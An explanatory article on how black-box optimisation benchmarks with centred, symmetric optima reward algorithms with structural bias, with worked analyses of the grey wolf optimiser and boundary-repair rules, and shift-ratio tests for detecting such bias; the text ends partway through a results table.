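# Benchmark regularities that optimisation algorithms exploit: central optima, fixed symmetries and randomised instances

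## Test functions for optimisers and the regularities built into them

Black-box optimisation is the search for a function's lowest value without a usable formula, by repeatedly choosing a point and obtaining the value there. Such problems are common in engineering. Ambrosini (2026), in *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets*, studies a free-form concrete roof whose shape depends on 85 adjustable heights. A structural simulation of each candidate shape takes about 0.4 seconds and returns only the roof's largest displacement under its own weight, which does not indicate which height to change next.

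A black-box optimiser is a program that chooses points to evaluate from a search domain, usually a box with a lower and an upper bound for each variable. The evaluation budget is the number of points it may try in one run. Ambrosini allows 1,200 evaluations on most of his problems, because designers cannot wait for many more, while the optimisers that win the competitions at the IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC) have settings suited to runs of ten thousand to a million evaluations.

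Real problems are awkward for testing optimisers because they are slow to evaluate and their true minimum is usually unknown, so nobody can tell how far a program's result is from it. Researchers therefore write artificial functions with a known minimum, which a computer can evaluate almost instantly. They measure the error, which is the best value the optimiser found minus the lowest possible value. Most optimisers use random numbers, so a single run is weak evidence of performance. Experimenters typically repeat the run 20 to 50 times and report the mean or median error.

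A comparison table has a row for each function and a column for each optimiser, with an average error in every cell. To compare the optimisers overall, researchers often rank them within each row and average the ranks down each column, ideally with a statistical test of whether the differences could be due to chance. Ranks ignore the size of the differences, so an optimiser with an error of 0.000001 against its rival's 0.00001 gains as much from that row as one with an error of 1 against its rival's 1,000.

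A handful of general-purpose methods, usually called metaheuristics, recur in these tables. Random search scatters points uniformly over the domain and keeps the best one. A genetic algorithm maintains a population of candidates, picks parents by their quality, then mixes and mutates them. Yao's *Intro to Evolutionary Computation* traces the method to John Holland and his students in the 1960s and 1970s, and notes that candidates were very often strings of bits. Differential evolution also maintains a population, but it builds a new candidate by adding the scaled difference between two members to a third. In particle swarm optimisation, each candidate, or particle, has a velocity steered by good positions found earlier. The basic method uses the particle's own best position and the best found by its neighbours or the whole swarm. *Comprehensive Learning Particle Swarm Optimizer for Global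 Optimization of Multimodal Functions* (Liang, Qin and colleagues, 2006) proposed a variant that draws on the best positions of all the other particles. CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, samples candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, which it moves, stretches and resizes after each batch to fit the better ones.

### Thirteen classic functions

The simplest test function is the sum of squares, known as Sphere:

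$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of variables and $x_i$ the value of the $i$-th one. The graph is a smooth bowl whose lowest value, 0, lies where every coordinate is zero. Rastrigin's function lays a ripple over the same bowl:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i^2-10\cos(2\pi x_i)+10\right)$$

The ripple makes a pit near every whole number, and an optimiser that only moves downhill ends at the bottom of the pit it started in. In the usual box from −5.12 to 5.12, each variable has 11 pits. With 30 variables, these combine into $11^{30}$ (more than $10^{31}$) local optima, points lower than everything close to them, and only the one at zero is the lowest overall.

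Ackley's function is the third standard example:

$$f(x)=20\left(1-e^{-r/5}\right)+\left(e-e^{c}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the square root of the average of the squared coordinates, and $c$ is the average of $\cos(2\pi x_i)$ over all coordinates. The first bracket produces a funnel that is steep near the origin and almost flat far from it, and the second adds ripples. Neither bracket can fall below 0, and the origin is the only point where both are 0.

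Published definitions of the same test function differ in the search box they use. GEATbx's *Example Functions*, the documentation of an optimisation toolbox, defines Sphere from −5.12 to 5.12, while other sources use −100 to 100. For Ackley, HEAL's *Real Valued Test Functions* (2013) gives ±32.768 and others give ±32. Each of these boxes is symmetric about zero, where both functions have their optimum, so the optimum is always at the exact centre.

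These three belong to a set of thirteen functions that papers have used for decades. The set matches the first thirteen of the 23 functions that Yao, Liu and Lin (1999), in *Evolutionary Programming Made Faster*, used to compare two ways of mutating candidates. Kůdela (2023), in *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, used the same thirteen to examine 90 published optimisers. He used 30 variables, a limit of 50,000 evaluations and 20 runs, and he counted any error below $10^{-8}$ as $10^{-8}$ because the problem is then solved for practical purposes. He classifies seven of the functions as having a single valley and six as having many. One of the seven, the quartic, is noisy because Yao and colleagues' version adds a random number between 0 and 1 to every value.

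The table below lists the positions of the optima, the error at the box's midpoint, and the mean errors that Kůdela measured for two respectable optimisers, ordinary differential evolution and L-SHADE. L-SHADE is a refinement of differential evolution that learns its settings from past successes and shrinks its population during the run. Many recent CEC competition entries are based on it.

| Function | Range of each variable | Each coordinate at the optimum | Error at the midpoint | L-SHADE | Differential evolution |
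|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F01 Sphere | ±100 | 0 | 0 | $10^{-8}$ | 0.038 |
| F02 Schwefel 2.22 | ±100 | 0 | 0 | 0.0000064 | 2.79 |
| F03 Schwefel 1.2 | ±100 | 0 | 0 | 0.00041 | 18,900 |
| F04 Schwefel 2.21 | ±100 | 0 | 0 | 0.0051 | 13.5 |
| F05 Rosenbrock | ±30 | 1 | 29 | 20.7 | 609 |
| F06 Step | ±100 | −0.5 | 7.5 | $10^{-8}$ | 6.68 |
| F07 Quartic with noise | ±1.28 | 0 | 0 (before noise) | 0.0032 | 0.086 |
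| F08 Schwefel 2.26 | ±500 | 420.9 | about 12,570 | 164 | 14,300 |
| F09 Rastrigin | ±5.12 | 0 | 0 | 10.8 | 398 |
| F10 Ackley | ±32 | 0 | 0 | 0.00000024 | 1.53 |
| F11 Griewank | ±600 | 0 | 0 | $10^{-8}$ | 1.07 |
| F12 Penalized 1 | ±50 | −1 | 1.67 | $10^{-8}$ | 1.13 |
| F13 Penalized 2 | ±50 | 1 | 3 | $10^{-8}$ | 6.36 |

### A program that evaluates one point

A program that evaluates only the midpoint of every variable's range has zero error on eight of the thirteen functions. It uses one evaluation out of 50,000 and ignores the value returned.

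This comparison excludes the noisy quartic, where a single noisy reading at the midpoint would average 0.5 and lose to both optimisers. On the other twelve functions, the midpoint beats differential evolution ten times. One of those wins is suspect because differential evolution's error of 14,300 on Schwefel 2.26 is worse than the average for a uniformly random point, so something other than weak search probably went wrong. Against L-SHADE, the midpoint wins on five functions, loses on five and draws on two. Most of its wins, except the one on Rastrigin, are too small to matter in practice, but a table of ranks would show the two as equal.

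The midpoint fails where the optimum lies elsewhere, and it fails worst on Schwefel 2.26:

$$f(x)=418.9829\,n-\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i\sin\left(\sqrt{|x_i|}\right)$$

In this form the minimum is again 0 up to rounding, but it lies near 420.97 in every coordinate of a box that ends at 500. At the midpoint the sine term is zero, so the error equals the full constant, about 12,570 for 30 variables. The other four off-centre optima are much closer to the midpoint. Rosenbrock and the two penalised functions have their optima one unit from zero in each coordinate, in boxes 60 or 100 units wide.

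The count of eight depends on how the Step function is defined. Yao and colleagues describe Step as a discontinuous function made of plateaus, because it rounds each variable to a whole number before squaring. Zero then lies on the lowest plateau, so the midpoint gets a perfect result on a ninth function. Kůdela's table has the variant without rounding, which is a Sphere with its centre moved to −0.5. *LDW-SCSA* (2018), a paper that proposes a new optimiser, prints the same variant.

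Nobody would publish the midpoint program, but an optimiser of several hundred lines can contain the same shortcut without its author noticing if one of its operations draws candidates towards the middle of the box. Its results in the table would then make it look like an excellent search algorithm.

### The regularities, and a cheap rule for each

A central optimum is the easiest regularity to exploit. A program can check the midpoint of the box or repeatedly shrink all its coordinates towards zero. On the Sphere function, halving every coordinate 23 times reduces the error from 300,000 at a corner of the box to below $10^{-8}$. Shrinking leads to the origin, which is the centre only if the box is symmetric about zero, as all thirteen boxes are.

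A less conspicuous but more damaging regularity is that all coordinates are equal at the optimum of every one of the thirteen functions: thirty zeros, thirty ones, or thirty copies of 420.9. The optimum therefore lies on the main diagonal of the box, and searching along that diagonal reduces a problem in 30 variables to a problem in one. A search in steps of 0.5 needs at most 2,401 evaluations, for the widest box, and lands exactly on the optimum of twelve functions. Schwefel 2.26, the only function in the set that defeats a preference for the centre, offers no protection against a preference for equal coordinates. The diagonal search passes through 421, where the error is about 0.004, whereas L-SHADE averaged an error of 164 with 50,000 evaluations.

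Rastrigin's $10^{31}$ local optima lie close to the whole numbers, on a regular grid, which makes the function easier to search than their number suggests. At whole-number points the cosine equals 1, the ripple cancels, and the formula reduces to the sum of squares, so a program that rounds its candidates to whole numbers is searching Sphere. A program that makes jumps of length 1 moves from the bottom of one pit almost to the bottom of the next without climbing in between. Ackley has the same weakness, because only its smooth funnel remains at whole-number points.

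Many of the functions also line up with the coordinate axes. Kůdela classes seven of the thirteen as separable, meaning an optimiser can minimise them one variable at a time. On Rastrigin, doing this by trying the 11 whole numbers from −5 to 5 in each of 30 variables takes 330 evaluations and finds the exact optimum. This method stops working if the function is rotated.

The last regularity concerns the relation between the function and the optimiser's starting points. Researchers commonly draw the first population uniformly at random from the box, as Yao and colleagues did. Such a population is symmetric about the centre, apart from chance, so its mean lies near the centre before the search begins. For 100 random points in the 30-variable Sphere box, the function values average 100,000, while the expected value at the points' mean position is 1,000. An optimiser that places a candidate at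 the mean of its population, or pulls members towards it, gets a hundredfold improvement from the first such step without gaining any information about the function. The same happens on other functions that are symmetric about a central optimum.

Researchers have criticised these layouts for decades. Whitley and colleagues, in *Evaluating Evolutionary Algorithms* (1996), objected that test suites of the time contained functions a simple hill-climber could solve. Liang, Suganthan and Deb, in *Novel Composition Test Functions for Numerical Global Optimization* (2005), pointed to algorithms that exploited equal coordinates at the global optimum and local optima lying along the axes. LaTorre, Molina and colleagues, in *Fairness in Bio-inspired Optimization Research* (2020), included a guideline that authors should move the optimum away from the centre and rotate the function to see whether the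 optimiser depends on the coordinate system. They add that many versions of genetic algorithms, particle swarms and differential evolution had exploited central optima, so the problem affects well-known methods too.

Suite designers acted on such complaints. LaTorre and colleagues list benchmark suites for continuous problems from 2005 onwards, all of which shift the optimum. BBOB, a widely used suite of 24 functions, mildly distorts some of them to make simple, well-understood functions less regular, as its documentation describes in *Function definitions*. *GNBG-Generated Test Suite for Box-Constrained Numerical Global Optimization* (Gandomi, Yazdani and colleagues, 2023) went further and deliberately varied symmetry, among other properties, across its 24 problems.

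### Why the old functions stayed in use

Better suites did not displace the classic thirteen, partly because the older functions are convenient. Each takes a line or two of code, its optimum is known, and new results can be tabulated beside those from older papers. Using them also grew from a habit into a norm. *Engineering Optimisation by Cuckoo Search* (2010), which applies a well-known metaheuristic to design problems, states that any new optimisation algorithm should also be tested on these benchmark functions, and then goes through Sphere, Ackley, Rastrigin and related functions.

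*A Literature Survey of Benchmark Functions For Global Optimization Problems* (2013) found that most papers used between a few and about two dozen functions, and that the field had no agreed set. Researchers still choose their own. LaTorre and colleagues regard this freedom as a serious problem, because readers can hardly tell whether a hand-picked selection happens to suit the algorithm under test. Someone who tries several versions of a new operator on Sphere, Rastrigin and Ackley, and keeps the one with the lowest errors, is selecting, perhaps unintentionally, for a preference for zero.

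Publishing incentives also favour test functions with central optima. Molina, Del Ser and colleagues (2025), in *The Paradox of Success in Evolutionary and Bioinspired Optimization*, describe a literature with more than 500 catalogued nature-inspired optimisers, many of which their creators compared only with basic versions of old methods. They cite Campelo and Aranha, who keep a critical catalogue of such algorithms and argue that, under pressure to publish, researchers see a new metaphor as a low-effort, low-risk route to a paper. Functions with central optima suit that route well because an algorithm biased towards the centre can report zero error on all of them. Some applied fields still use these functions. Ambrosini wrote in October 2026 that in architectural design studies, functions with centred optima "remain the usual sanity check".

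Yao and colleagues originally used the set to find out when long random jumps help an optimiser and when they hurt. They needed functions of differing shape, and they compared two programs that differed only in the distribution of the jumps. A regularity that favours both programs equally does limited harm in such an experiment. It does far more harm when the set is used, as it later was, to compare unrelated algorithms and conclude that one of them is the best optimiser available. Yao and colleagues did warn that with too small a test set, an algorithm may end up biased towards the chosen problems in a way that is useless for others.

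The classic functions may also be too easy, wherever the optimum lies. *Empirical review of standard benchmark functions using evolutionary global optimization* (2012) examined how the effort of solving them grows with the number of variables. It describes Schwefel's function as less symmetric than Rastrigin's, and the optimum is near the edge of the search box, yet the effort still grew more slowly than the square of the number of variables. The review concludes that this is far better than one should expect on real problems, and that the function has limited value for testing algorithms meant to solve them.

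### What "general ability" can mean

Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem establishes that, averaged over all possible functions, every search algorithm performs equally well. An optimiser that beats random search on some functions must therefore lose to it on others. Papers that introduce an optimiser tend to present success on a test set as evidence of general ability, but the theorem limits how general that ability can be.

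The theorem implies that every optimiser needs some assumption about the functions it will meet, but some assumptions hold for more real problems than others. Differential evolution and CMA-ES assume that good points tend to have good neighbours, which is true of roofs, engines and many other things. A preference for the centre assumes that the best point is the midpoint of the box, which is true only when whoever set the bounds happened to centre them on that point. Widening one bound of the roof problem by a metre moves the midpoint but leaves the physics unchanged.

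Ambrosini's study shows two kinds of failure. His own hybrid of CMA-ES and differential evolution had the best median on all seven shifted and rotated functions with 30 variables, against ten rivals. On a building-performance problem with 22 variables, four of them yes-or-no choices, it came eighth on two objectives and ninth on the third, while methods based on differential evolution led. The theorem leads us to expect this kind of limit, because the new problem has a different structure and suits a different method. Harris hawks optimisation, a popular swarm method, failed differently. It ranked first of eleven on the functions in their original, centred form with 30 variables, and last once Ambrosini had shifted and rotated them. The functions were largely the same, with the same bowls and ripples, so Harris hawks is not a strong optimiser for those shapes, although the first ranking appeared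 to show that it was.

A defensible claim of general ability should therefore name a class of problems and survive changes that don't affect their difficulty, such as moving the optimum within the box or rotating the axes. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Transformation Using a Parameterized CEC 2017 Benchmark* (2026) similarly treats results on test functions as valid within the scope of a given benchmark, not as grounds for generalising to all classes of problem. In *Benchmarking that Matters*, Kononova, van Stein and colleagues (2026), a group of seventeen that includes Kůdela, hold that the modern BBOB and CEC suites are good at isolating particular algorithmic phenomena but poorly reflect the structure, constraints and limited information of real optimisation tasks.

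## How an algorithm comes to favour the centre or the origin

Kůdela found that Harris hawks optimisation, among other methods, is biased towards the centre of the search box. The method dropped from first place to last when Ambrosini shifted and rotated his test functions. A single line of arithmetic can cause such a bias. Several kinds of arithmetic do so, some much more strongly than others.

Structural bias is a preference for some regions of the search domain that comes from the algorithm and not from the function values. Kononova, Corne and colleagues introduced the concept in *Structural bias in population-based algorithms* (2018, first published in 2015). They suspect that designers overlook it because a random starting population can reach every part of the domain, even though it may not reach every part equally easily. Their example is a hill-climber that starts at a random point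 anywhere in the domain but moves only in whole-number steps, so it cannot reach most of the domain from any given start. They also compare a biased algorithm to a tilted pinball machine, where the player still influences the ball but it keeps rolling to the lower side.

Centre bias is structural bias towards the middle of the box, and origin bias is structural bias towards the point whose coordinates are all zero. The simplest operations that cause them are

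$$\text{centre bias: } x' = m + c\,(x-m) \qquad\qquad \text{origin bias: } x' = c\,x$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the variable's range and $c$ is a number between 0 and 1. In a box from −100 to 100 the midpoint is zero and the two formulas are identical. In a box from −50 to 150 the midpoint is 50. With $c=0.5$, a point at 90 then moves to 70 under the centre formula and to 45 under the origin formula, and repeating the step leads to 50 in one case and to 0 in the other.

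Xu, Zhong and Yu (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes*, used a box of this lopsided shape to tell origin bias from centre bias. Of the 149 human-designed optimisers they had flagged as biased on five-variable problems, they classed 128 as origin-biased and 18 as centre-biased. The difference matters in applications, where bounds are rarely symmetric about zero. If a wall must be between 2 and 10 millimetres thick, zero lies outside the allowed range, and an origin-biased optimiser will tend to push its candidates towards 2 millimetres.

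### Why the weights must sum to one

Suppose an optimiser is choosing an oven temperature, and the engineer switches from degrees Celsius to kelvins. Every temperature rises by 273.15, but the oven is the same, so a sensible optimiser should go on to try the same physical settings as before. This property is called translation invariance. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Design of Translation, Scale, and Rotation Invariant Variation Operators for Metaheuristics*, define it for an operation $h$ that builds a new coordinate from old ones:

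$$h(x_1+b,\;x_2+b,\;\dots)=h(x_1,\;x_2,\;\dots)+b \quad\text{for every } b$$

In many metaheuristics the new coordinate is a weighted sum of old ones, $r_1x_1+r_2x_2+\dots$. Adding $b$ to every old coordinate gives

$$\sum_i r_i(x_i+b)=\sum_i r_i x_i+b\sum_i r_i$$

The definition requires the last term to equal $b$, which happens for every $b$ only if the weights sum to one. A difference between old points, such as $c\,(x_2-x_3)$, has weights $c$ and $-c$, which sum to zero, so an algorithm can use any number of these differences.

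If the weights sum to 0.9, two parents at 200 °C have a child at 180 °C. In kelvins, the same parents are at 473.15 and their child is at 425.8, or about 153 °C, so the choice of unit changes the search. New points are pulled towards zero when the weights sum to less than one and pushed away from it when they sum to more. Tian and colleagues also prove more generally that a smooth operation is translation invariant exactly when the new point equals an old point plus some function of the differences between old points.

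Tian and colleagues tested the effect by damaging a common crossover operator for genetic algorithms. The original creates a child by adding to one parent a random multiple of the difference between the two parents, so the parents' weights sum to one. The damaged version first multiplies that parent by 0.1. Two identical parents at 6 then have a child at 0.6, and two such children have a child at 0.06. On six functions with 30 variables and the optimum at zero, the damaged operator beat the original every time. Its average error on Rastrigin was exactly 0, against 42 for the original, and on Schwefel 2.22 it was about $10^{-49}$, against 5.4. They then moved the optimum to −6 in every coordinate. The original's average error on Schwefel 2.22 hardly changed, at 5.2, while the damaged version's rose to about $10^{12}$.

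Differential evolution meets the condition. Its basic step is $x_1+F(x_2-x_3)$, where $F$ is a fixed scale factor, and the weights $1$, $F$ and $-F$ sum to one. Crossover then copies each coordinate from either the new point or an existing member of the population, so it also doesn't depend on where zero is.

Particle swarm optimisation is harder to check because of the velocities. Hansen, Ros and colleagues (2008), in *PSO Facing Non-Separable and Ill-Conditioned Problems*, remove them by writing the velocity as the difference between the particle's last two positions. In each coordinate, the next position is then

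$$x^{t+1}=x^t+w\,(x^t-x^{t-1})+U\,(p-x^t)+V\,(g-x^t)$$

Here $p$ is the particle's own best position, $g$ is the best position known to the particles that inform it, $w$ is a constant, and $U$ and $V$ are random numbers. The weights on the four positions, $1+w-U-V$, $-w$, $U$ and $V$, always sum to one.

Hansen and colleagues argue that translation invariance should be taken for granted in continuous search. An algorithm without it has a built-in assumption about where the optimum lies that is unrelated to the problem, and they call the good results this produces on many test sets "entirely artificial". The choice of starting point is also an assumption about where the optimum lies, but they treat it differently because a user can base it on knowledge of the problem. Strictly, a whole run is translation invariant only if the starting swarm also moves with the function.

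The weight condition detects origin bias but can miss centre bias, because an operation may include the bounds of the box in its weighted sum. Moving a point halfway to the midpoint of the box gives the point a weight of 0.5 and each bound a weight of 0.25. These weights sum to one, so the operation is unaffected if the box and the function move together. The preference for the centre shows when the optimum moves while the box stays fixed, as in most tests.

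### The grey wolf optimiser, step by step

Mirjalili, Mirjalili and Lewis (2014), in *Grey Wolf Optimizer*, proposed a swarm method inspired by wolves hunting in a pack. It treats the three best positions as leaders. For each leader, with position $X_p$, a wolf at position $X$ calculates

$$D=|C\,X_p-X|,\qquad X'=X_p-A\,D$$

and then moves to the average of the three results. The calculation uses fresh random numbers for every coordinate. $C$ lies between 0 and 2, and $A$ lies between $-a$ and $a$, where $a$ falls steadily from 2 to 0 during the run.

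$D$ is not the actual distance between the wolf and the leader, because $C$ multiplies only the leader's position. Suppose the leader and the wolf are both at coordinate 100, so the distance between them is zero. With $C=0.4$ and $A=0.5$, $D$ is $|40-100|=60$, and the wolf moves to $100-30=70$. This step is a weighted sum of the two positions, with weights of 1.2 for the leader and −0.5 for the wolf, which total 0.7. If both are at coordinate 0, $D$ is 0 for any $C$, and the wolf stays where it is.

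Averaged over many draws, the formula places the wolf exactly on the leader, because $A$ is as likely to be negative as positive. With $A=-0.5$, the wolf at 100 would have moved to 130. The origin therefore does not attract the wolves directly. It is special because it is the only place where the random scatter disappears. When the wolf and the leader share a coordinate $p$, the formula moves the wolf by $A\,|C-1|\,|p|$, and the average size of this movement is $a|p|/4$. Halfway through the run, when $a$ is 1, that is 25 units for a leader at 100 and 0.00025 units for a leader at 0.001. Averaging over three leaders reduces the scatter but doesn't remove it.

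On a function with its optimum at zero, this works very well as a step-size rule. Wolves that land nearer to zero become the new leaders, the scatter shrinks in proportion, and the next round searches a smaller region around a better point. The error can fall by many orders of magnitude well before the end of the run. If the optimum is at 100, a wolf that finds it cannot refine its position, because the formula keeps moving the pack tens of units away. The scatter there shrinks only because $a$ does. With 1 per cent of the run left, the average movement for a single leader is still half a unit.

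Liu, Niu and colleagues (2019) showed in *The defect of the Grey Wolf optimization algorithm and its verification method* that the grey wolf optimizer performs worse as the optimum moves away from 0, according to the summary in *A greedy non‐hierarchical grey wolf optimizer for real‐world optimization* (2021). Tsai, in *Corrected grey wolf optimizer for continuous optimization*, repairs the formula by removing the factor $C$ and the absolute value. Removing $C$ is the change that matters for the origin, because $D$ then depends only on the difference between wolf and leader, so a wolf that has reached its leader stays there, whether the leader is at 0 or at 100. The absolute value only affects the direction of the step, which the sign of $A$ already makes random.

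### Averaging parents, and the size of the population

An algorithm can satisfy the weight condition and still drift towards the centre. If two parents lie at random positions in a box from −100 to 100, each is on average 50 units from the centre in any one coordinate, but their midpoint is on average only 33 units away. The midpoint tends to be closer because the parents lie on all sides of the centre. The location of zero has no effect, since the weights of 0.5 and 0.5 sum to one.

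Many genetic algorithms soften this effect by letting the child fall somewhat outside the interval between its parents. Kononova and colleagues examined a typical one, in which the child is $x_1+\alpha(x_2-x_1)$ and $\alpha$ is a random number between $-d$ and $1+d$. If the algorithm picks the parents at random, the variance of the children before mutation is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,(1+d+d^2)$$

times the variance of the population. For their setting of $d=0.25$ this factor is 0.875, and it stays below one until $d$ reaches about 0.37. Each generation of children is therefore a little more tightly packed than the last, apart from the spread that mutation adds back. Kononova and colleagues prove for a simplified version of the algorithm that the population contracts on average whenever its variance exceeds a threshold, and that the threshold approaches zero as the population grows.

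They then ran the full algorithm on a function that returns random numbers and so gives no reason to prefer any location. They used 30 variables and 300,000 evaluations, with 50 runs for each population size. With 5 members, the best final points showed barely any preference for the centre. The preference was more pronounced with 20 members and very clear with 100, when the corners of the box were almost empty. Practitioners commonly enlarge the population to broaden the search, but here a larger population strengthened the preference for the centre.

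Kononova and colleagues explain the role of population size by a snowball effect, in which parents that happen to be close together produce children nearby, making the area denser still. A simpler cause probably also contributes. When a population contracts, its points move towards their mean, and the mean of 100 random points is usually much closer to the centre of the box than the mean of 5. The mean of a larger population also drifts less during the run.

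Particle swarm optimisation gave a different pattern. With 5 particles the final points gathered around the corners, with 20 they came closest to an even spread, and with 100 they leaned towards one corner and avoided the opposite one. Kononova and colleagues could not trace this to any single operation and attribute it to the combination. Their choice of starting velocities may have contributed, since every particle's velocity had components between 0 and 0.1, so the whole swarm set off towards the same corner.

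These preferences are much weaker than the grey wolf optimiser's, and the function values can override them. Kononova and colleagues describe a run as a contest between the function's pull and the algorithm's. On a shifted and rotated Ackley function with its optimum on the edge of the box, their genetic algorithm reached similar final values with all three population sizes, but the larger populations failed to find good solutions near the edge. On two of the other test functions, population size made no visible difference. Functions with one valley, or nearly one, tended to be the least sensitive, presumably because their pull is consistent.

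### Repairing points that leave the box

The grey wolf that jumped from 100 to 130 would have left a box that ends at 100, and the optimiser needs a rule for handling points outside the box. Papers often don't discuss this rule, although the optimiser can need it constantly. *Infeasibility and structural bias in Differential Evolution* (Caraffini, Kononova and Corne, 2019) gives a rough calculation. If each coordinate of a new point independently has a probability $p$ of falling outside, the probability that the point needs repair is $1-(1-p)^n$ for $n$ variables. With $p=0.045$, this is 75 per cent for 30 variables and 99 per cent for 100.

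*Quantifying the Impact of Boundary Constraint Handling Methods on Differential Evolution* (Boks, Kononova and Wang, 2021) lists thirteen rules in use. The table shows the results of applying six of them to the point (130, 60), which lies outside a box from −100 to 100.

| Rule | Repaired point | Where it tends to put points |
|---|---|---|
| Clip to the bound | (100, 60) | Exactly on the bound |
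| Reflect at the bound | (70, 60) | Inside, near the bound for small overshoots |
| Wrap around | (−70, 60) | Near the opposite bound for small overshoots |
| Go halfway between the bound and the point that was mutated (here 80) | (90, 60) | Between the bound and earlier points |
| Draw the offending coordinate again at random | (−100 to 100, 60) | Anywhere, on average at the centre |
| Scale the whole point towards the midpoint of the box | (100, 46) | On the bound in one coordinate, nearer the centre in the others |

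The last rule changes a coordinate that was already within its bounds. Clipping has the opposite tendency and puts many points on the bounds, so Xu and colleagues treat coordinates lying exactly on a bound as a sign of clipping. An optimiser can also reject points outside the bounds, usually by giving them a very bad function value. Boks and colleagues combined the thirteen rules with 28 variants of differential evolution and ran them on the 24 BBOB functions. The choice of rule substantially affected the best values found. On the separable functions, rejection was among the better choices for most variants.

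Caraffini and colleagues examined how such rules affect structural bias. They ran eight versions of differential evolution with each of three rules (clipping, wrapping and rejection by penalty) and with populations of 5, 20 and 100. Judging by eye from plots of the final points, they found clear bias in only one version, current-to-best/1/bin, whose points accumulated towards the centre. Population size made little difference. The basic step of current-to-best/1/bin moves a member part of the way towards the best one and adds a scaled difference. The result often lies between two existing points, which may explain the resemblance to a genetic algorithm that blends parents.

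The bias appeared with clipping and wrapping but vanished with the penalty. In differential evolution a new point replaces its parent only if it is at least as good, so the algorithm discards a penalised point instead of moving it. A genetic algorithm with the same penalty still showed a visible but not strong bias, so repair cannot be the only cause there. Current-to-best also lost its visible bias when Caraffini and colleagues replaced its crossover with one that copies fewer coordinates. They conclude that an algorithm's bias is not the sum of its parts' biases, and that operations that look harmless separately can produce bias together.

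Their conclusion that differential evolution is robust against structural bias depends on the settings they used. They chose a very small scale factor, $F=0.1$, to keep the search inside the box as much as possible. van Stein, Caraffini and Kononova (2021), in *Emergence of Structural Bias in Differential Evolution*, tested a much wider range of settings, with 10,980 configurations, six rules for handling points outside the box and scale factors from 0.05 to 2. They ran each configuration 600 times and used a statistical test to check for bias. They found mild bias in 4,737 configurations and strong bias in 1,343, in some cases towards the centre and in others towards the edges.

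The rule for handling outside points had the strongest influence on bias, and clipping was by far the worst. For most versions that used clipping, Boks and colleagues advise keeping both the scale factor and the crossover rate below 0.48 to avoid bias. The choice of basic step mattered little, and larger populations were slightly more biased. The totals overstate the problem in ordinary use, since half of the scale factors tested were above 1, a range that they say is rarely considered effective. Larger scale factors generally mean longer jumps and more repairs, which is probably the main reason the two studies' results differ so much.

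### Did designers intend it?

The evidence about designers' intentions is indirect, but most of it suggests that the bias arose by accident and persisted because it produced good test results. A designer who wanted to exploit central optima would do best to aim for the midpoint of the box, which works whatever the bounds are. Xu and colleagues found that most biased methods instead favour zero, as one would expect if the designer had multiplied a position by a random number to add variety, without considering that this treats zero differently from other points. The finding does not rule out intent, because aiming for zero works just as well as aiming for the midpoint when the box is symmetric about zero.

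Mirjalili and colleagues tested the grey wolf method on 29 well-known functions and took its results on single-valley functions as proof of "superior exploitation", the ability to refine a good solution. But when a function's optimum is at zero, a method can also achieve low errors because its scatter happens to vanish there. The hunting metaphor may also have drawn attention away from the algebra. In *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms*, Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022) analysed six such methods component by component and described them in the subtitle as "misleading optimization techniques inspired by bestial metaphors".

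Kůdela's sample of methods goes back to 1987, but the earliest one in which he found the bias dates from 2012. Functions with central optima had long been standard by then, so they probably don't explain the bias on their own. It also required a steady supply of new operators, which the rush of metaphor-based methods provided.

Selection by score can preserve a bias that nobody planned. When Xu and colleagues had a language model write optimisers, biased code sometimes took the lead whether or not the training functions had central optima. It lasted to the end in five of the six runs with central optima and in none of the three without, though these are small numbers of runs.

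Skilled designers also miss such flaws. Kononova and colleagues recall that the computer scientist Donald Knuth once built a deliberately complicated procedure to generate "super-random" ten-digit numbers, then found that it could get stuck on the single value 6065038420. The paper by Liu and colleagues on the grey wolf optimiser's defect appeared five years after the original paper, although the formula is short enough to check by hand. *A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020) acknowledges that a preference for the centre is not easy to avoid, and recommends that designers at least not evaluate their algorithms on benchmarks that reward it.

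## Tests that detect a preference for one region

Researchers test for biases by running the algorithm, because its formulas don't reliably reveal them. Some biases, like the small particle swarm's preference for corners, have no obvious source in any one operation. One kind of test moves the optimum and checks whether the errors grow. Another removes the function's guidance and looks at where the algorithm searches.

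### Moving the optimum and comparing errors

Kůdela compares an optimiser's errors on the thirteen classic functions with its errors on slightly displaced copies:

1. Run the optimiser 20 times on each function, with 30 variables and 50,000 evaluations per run, and take the mean error.
2. Replace each function $f(x)$ with $f(x+s)$, where every coordinate of $s$ is 10 per cent of the width of the box, and repeat the runs. The box itself stays put. On Sphere the shift is 20, so the optimum moves from 0 to −20 in every coordinate.
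3. Raise any error below $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-8}$.
4. Divide the shifted error by the original error for each function. This is the shift ratio.
5. Take the geometric mean of the thirteen ratios, and report centre bias if it exceeds 10.

A shift this small barely changes the problem, so an unbiased optimiser should have ratios near 1. Kůdela demonstrates the test on five methods: differential evolution, L-SHADE, the artificial bee colony (2008), the satin bowerbird optimizer (2017) and the Runge Kutta optimizer (2021).

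| Function | Bee colony | Differential evolution | L-SHADE | Satin bowerbird | Runge Kutta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F01 Sphere | 0.81 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 2.05 | 130 |
| F02 Schwefel 2.22 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 49,500 | 205,000,000 |
| F03 Schwefel 1.2 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.01 | 6.14 | 5,030,000 |
| F04 Schwefel 2.21 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 254,000,000 |
| F05 Rosenbrock | 9.86 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 2.07 | 1.58 |
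| F06 Step | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.79 | 174 |
| F07 Quartic with noise | 1.55 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.88 | 176 |
| F08 Schwefel 2.26 | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.86 | 1.17 |
| F09 Rastrigin | 1.22 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.41 | 2,990,000,000 |
| F10 Ackley | 0.87 | 0.94 | 1.08 | 1.16 | 286,000,000 |
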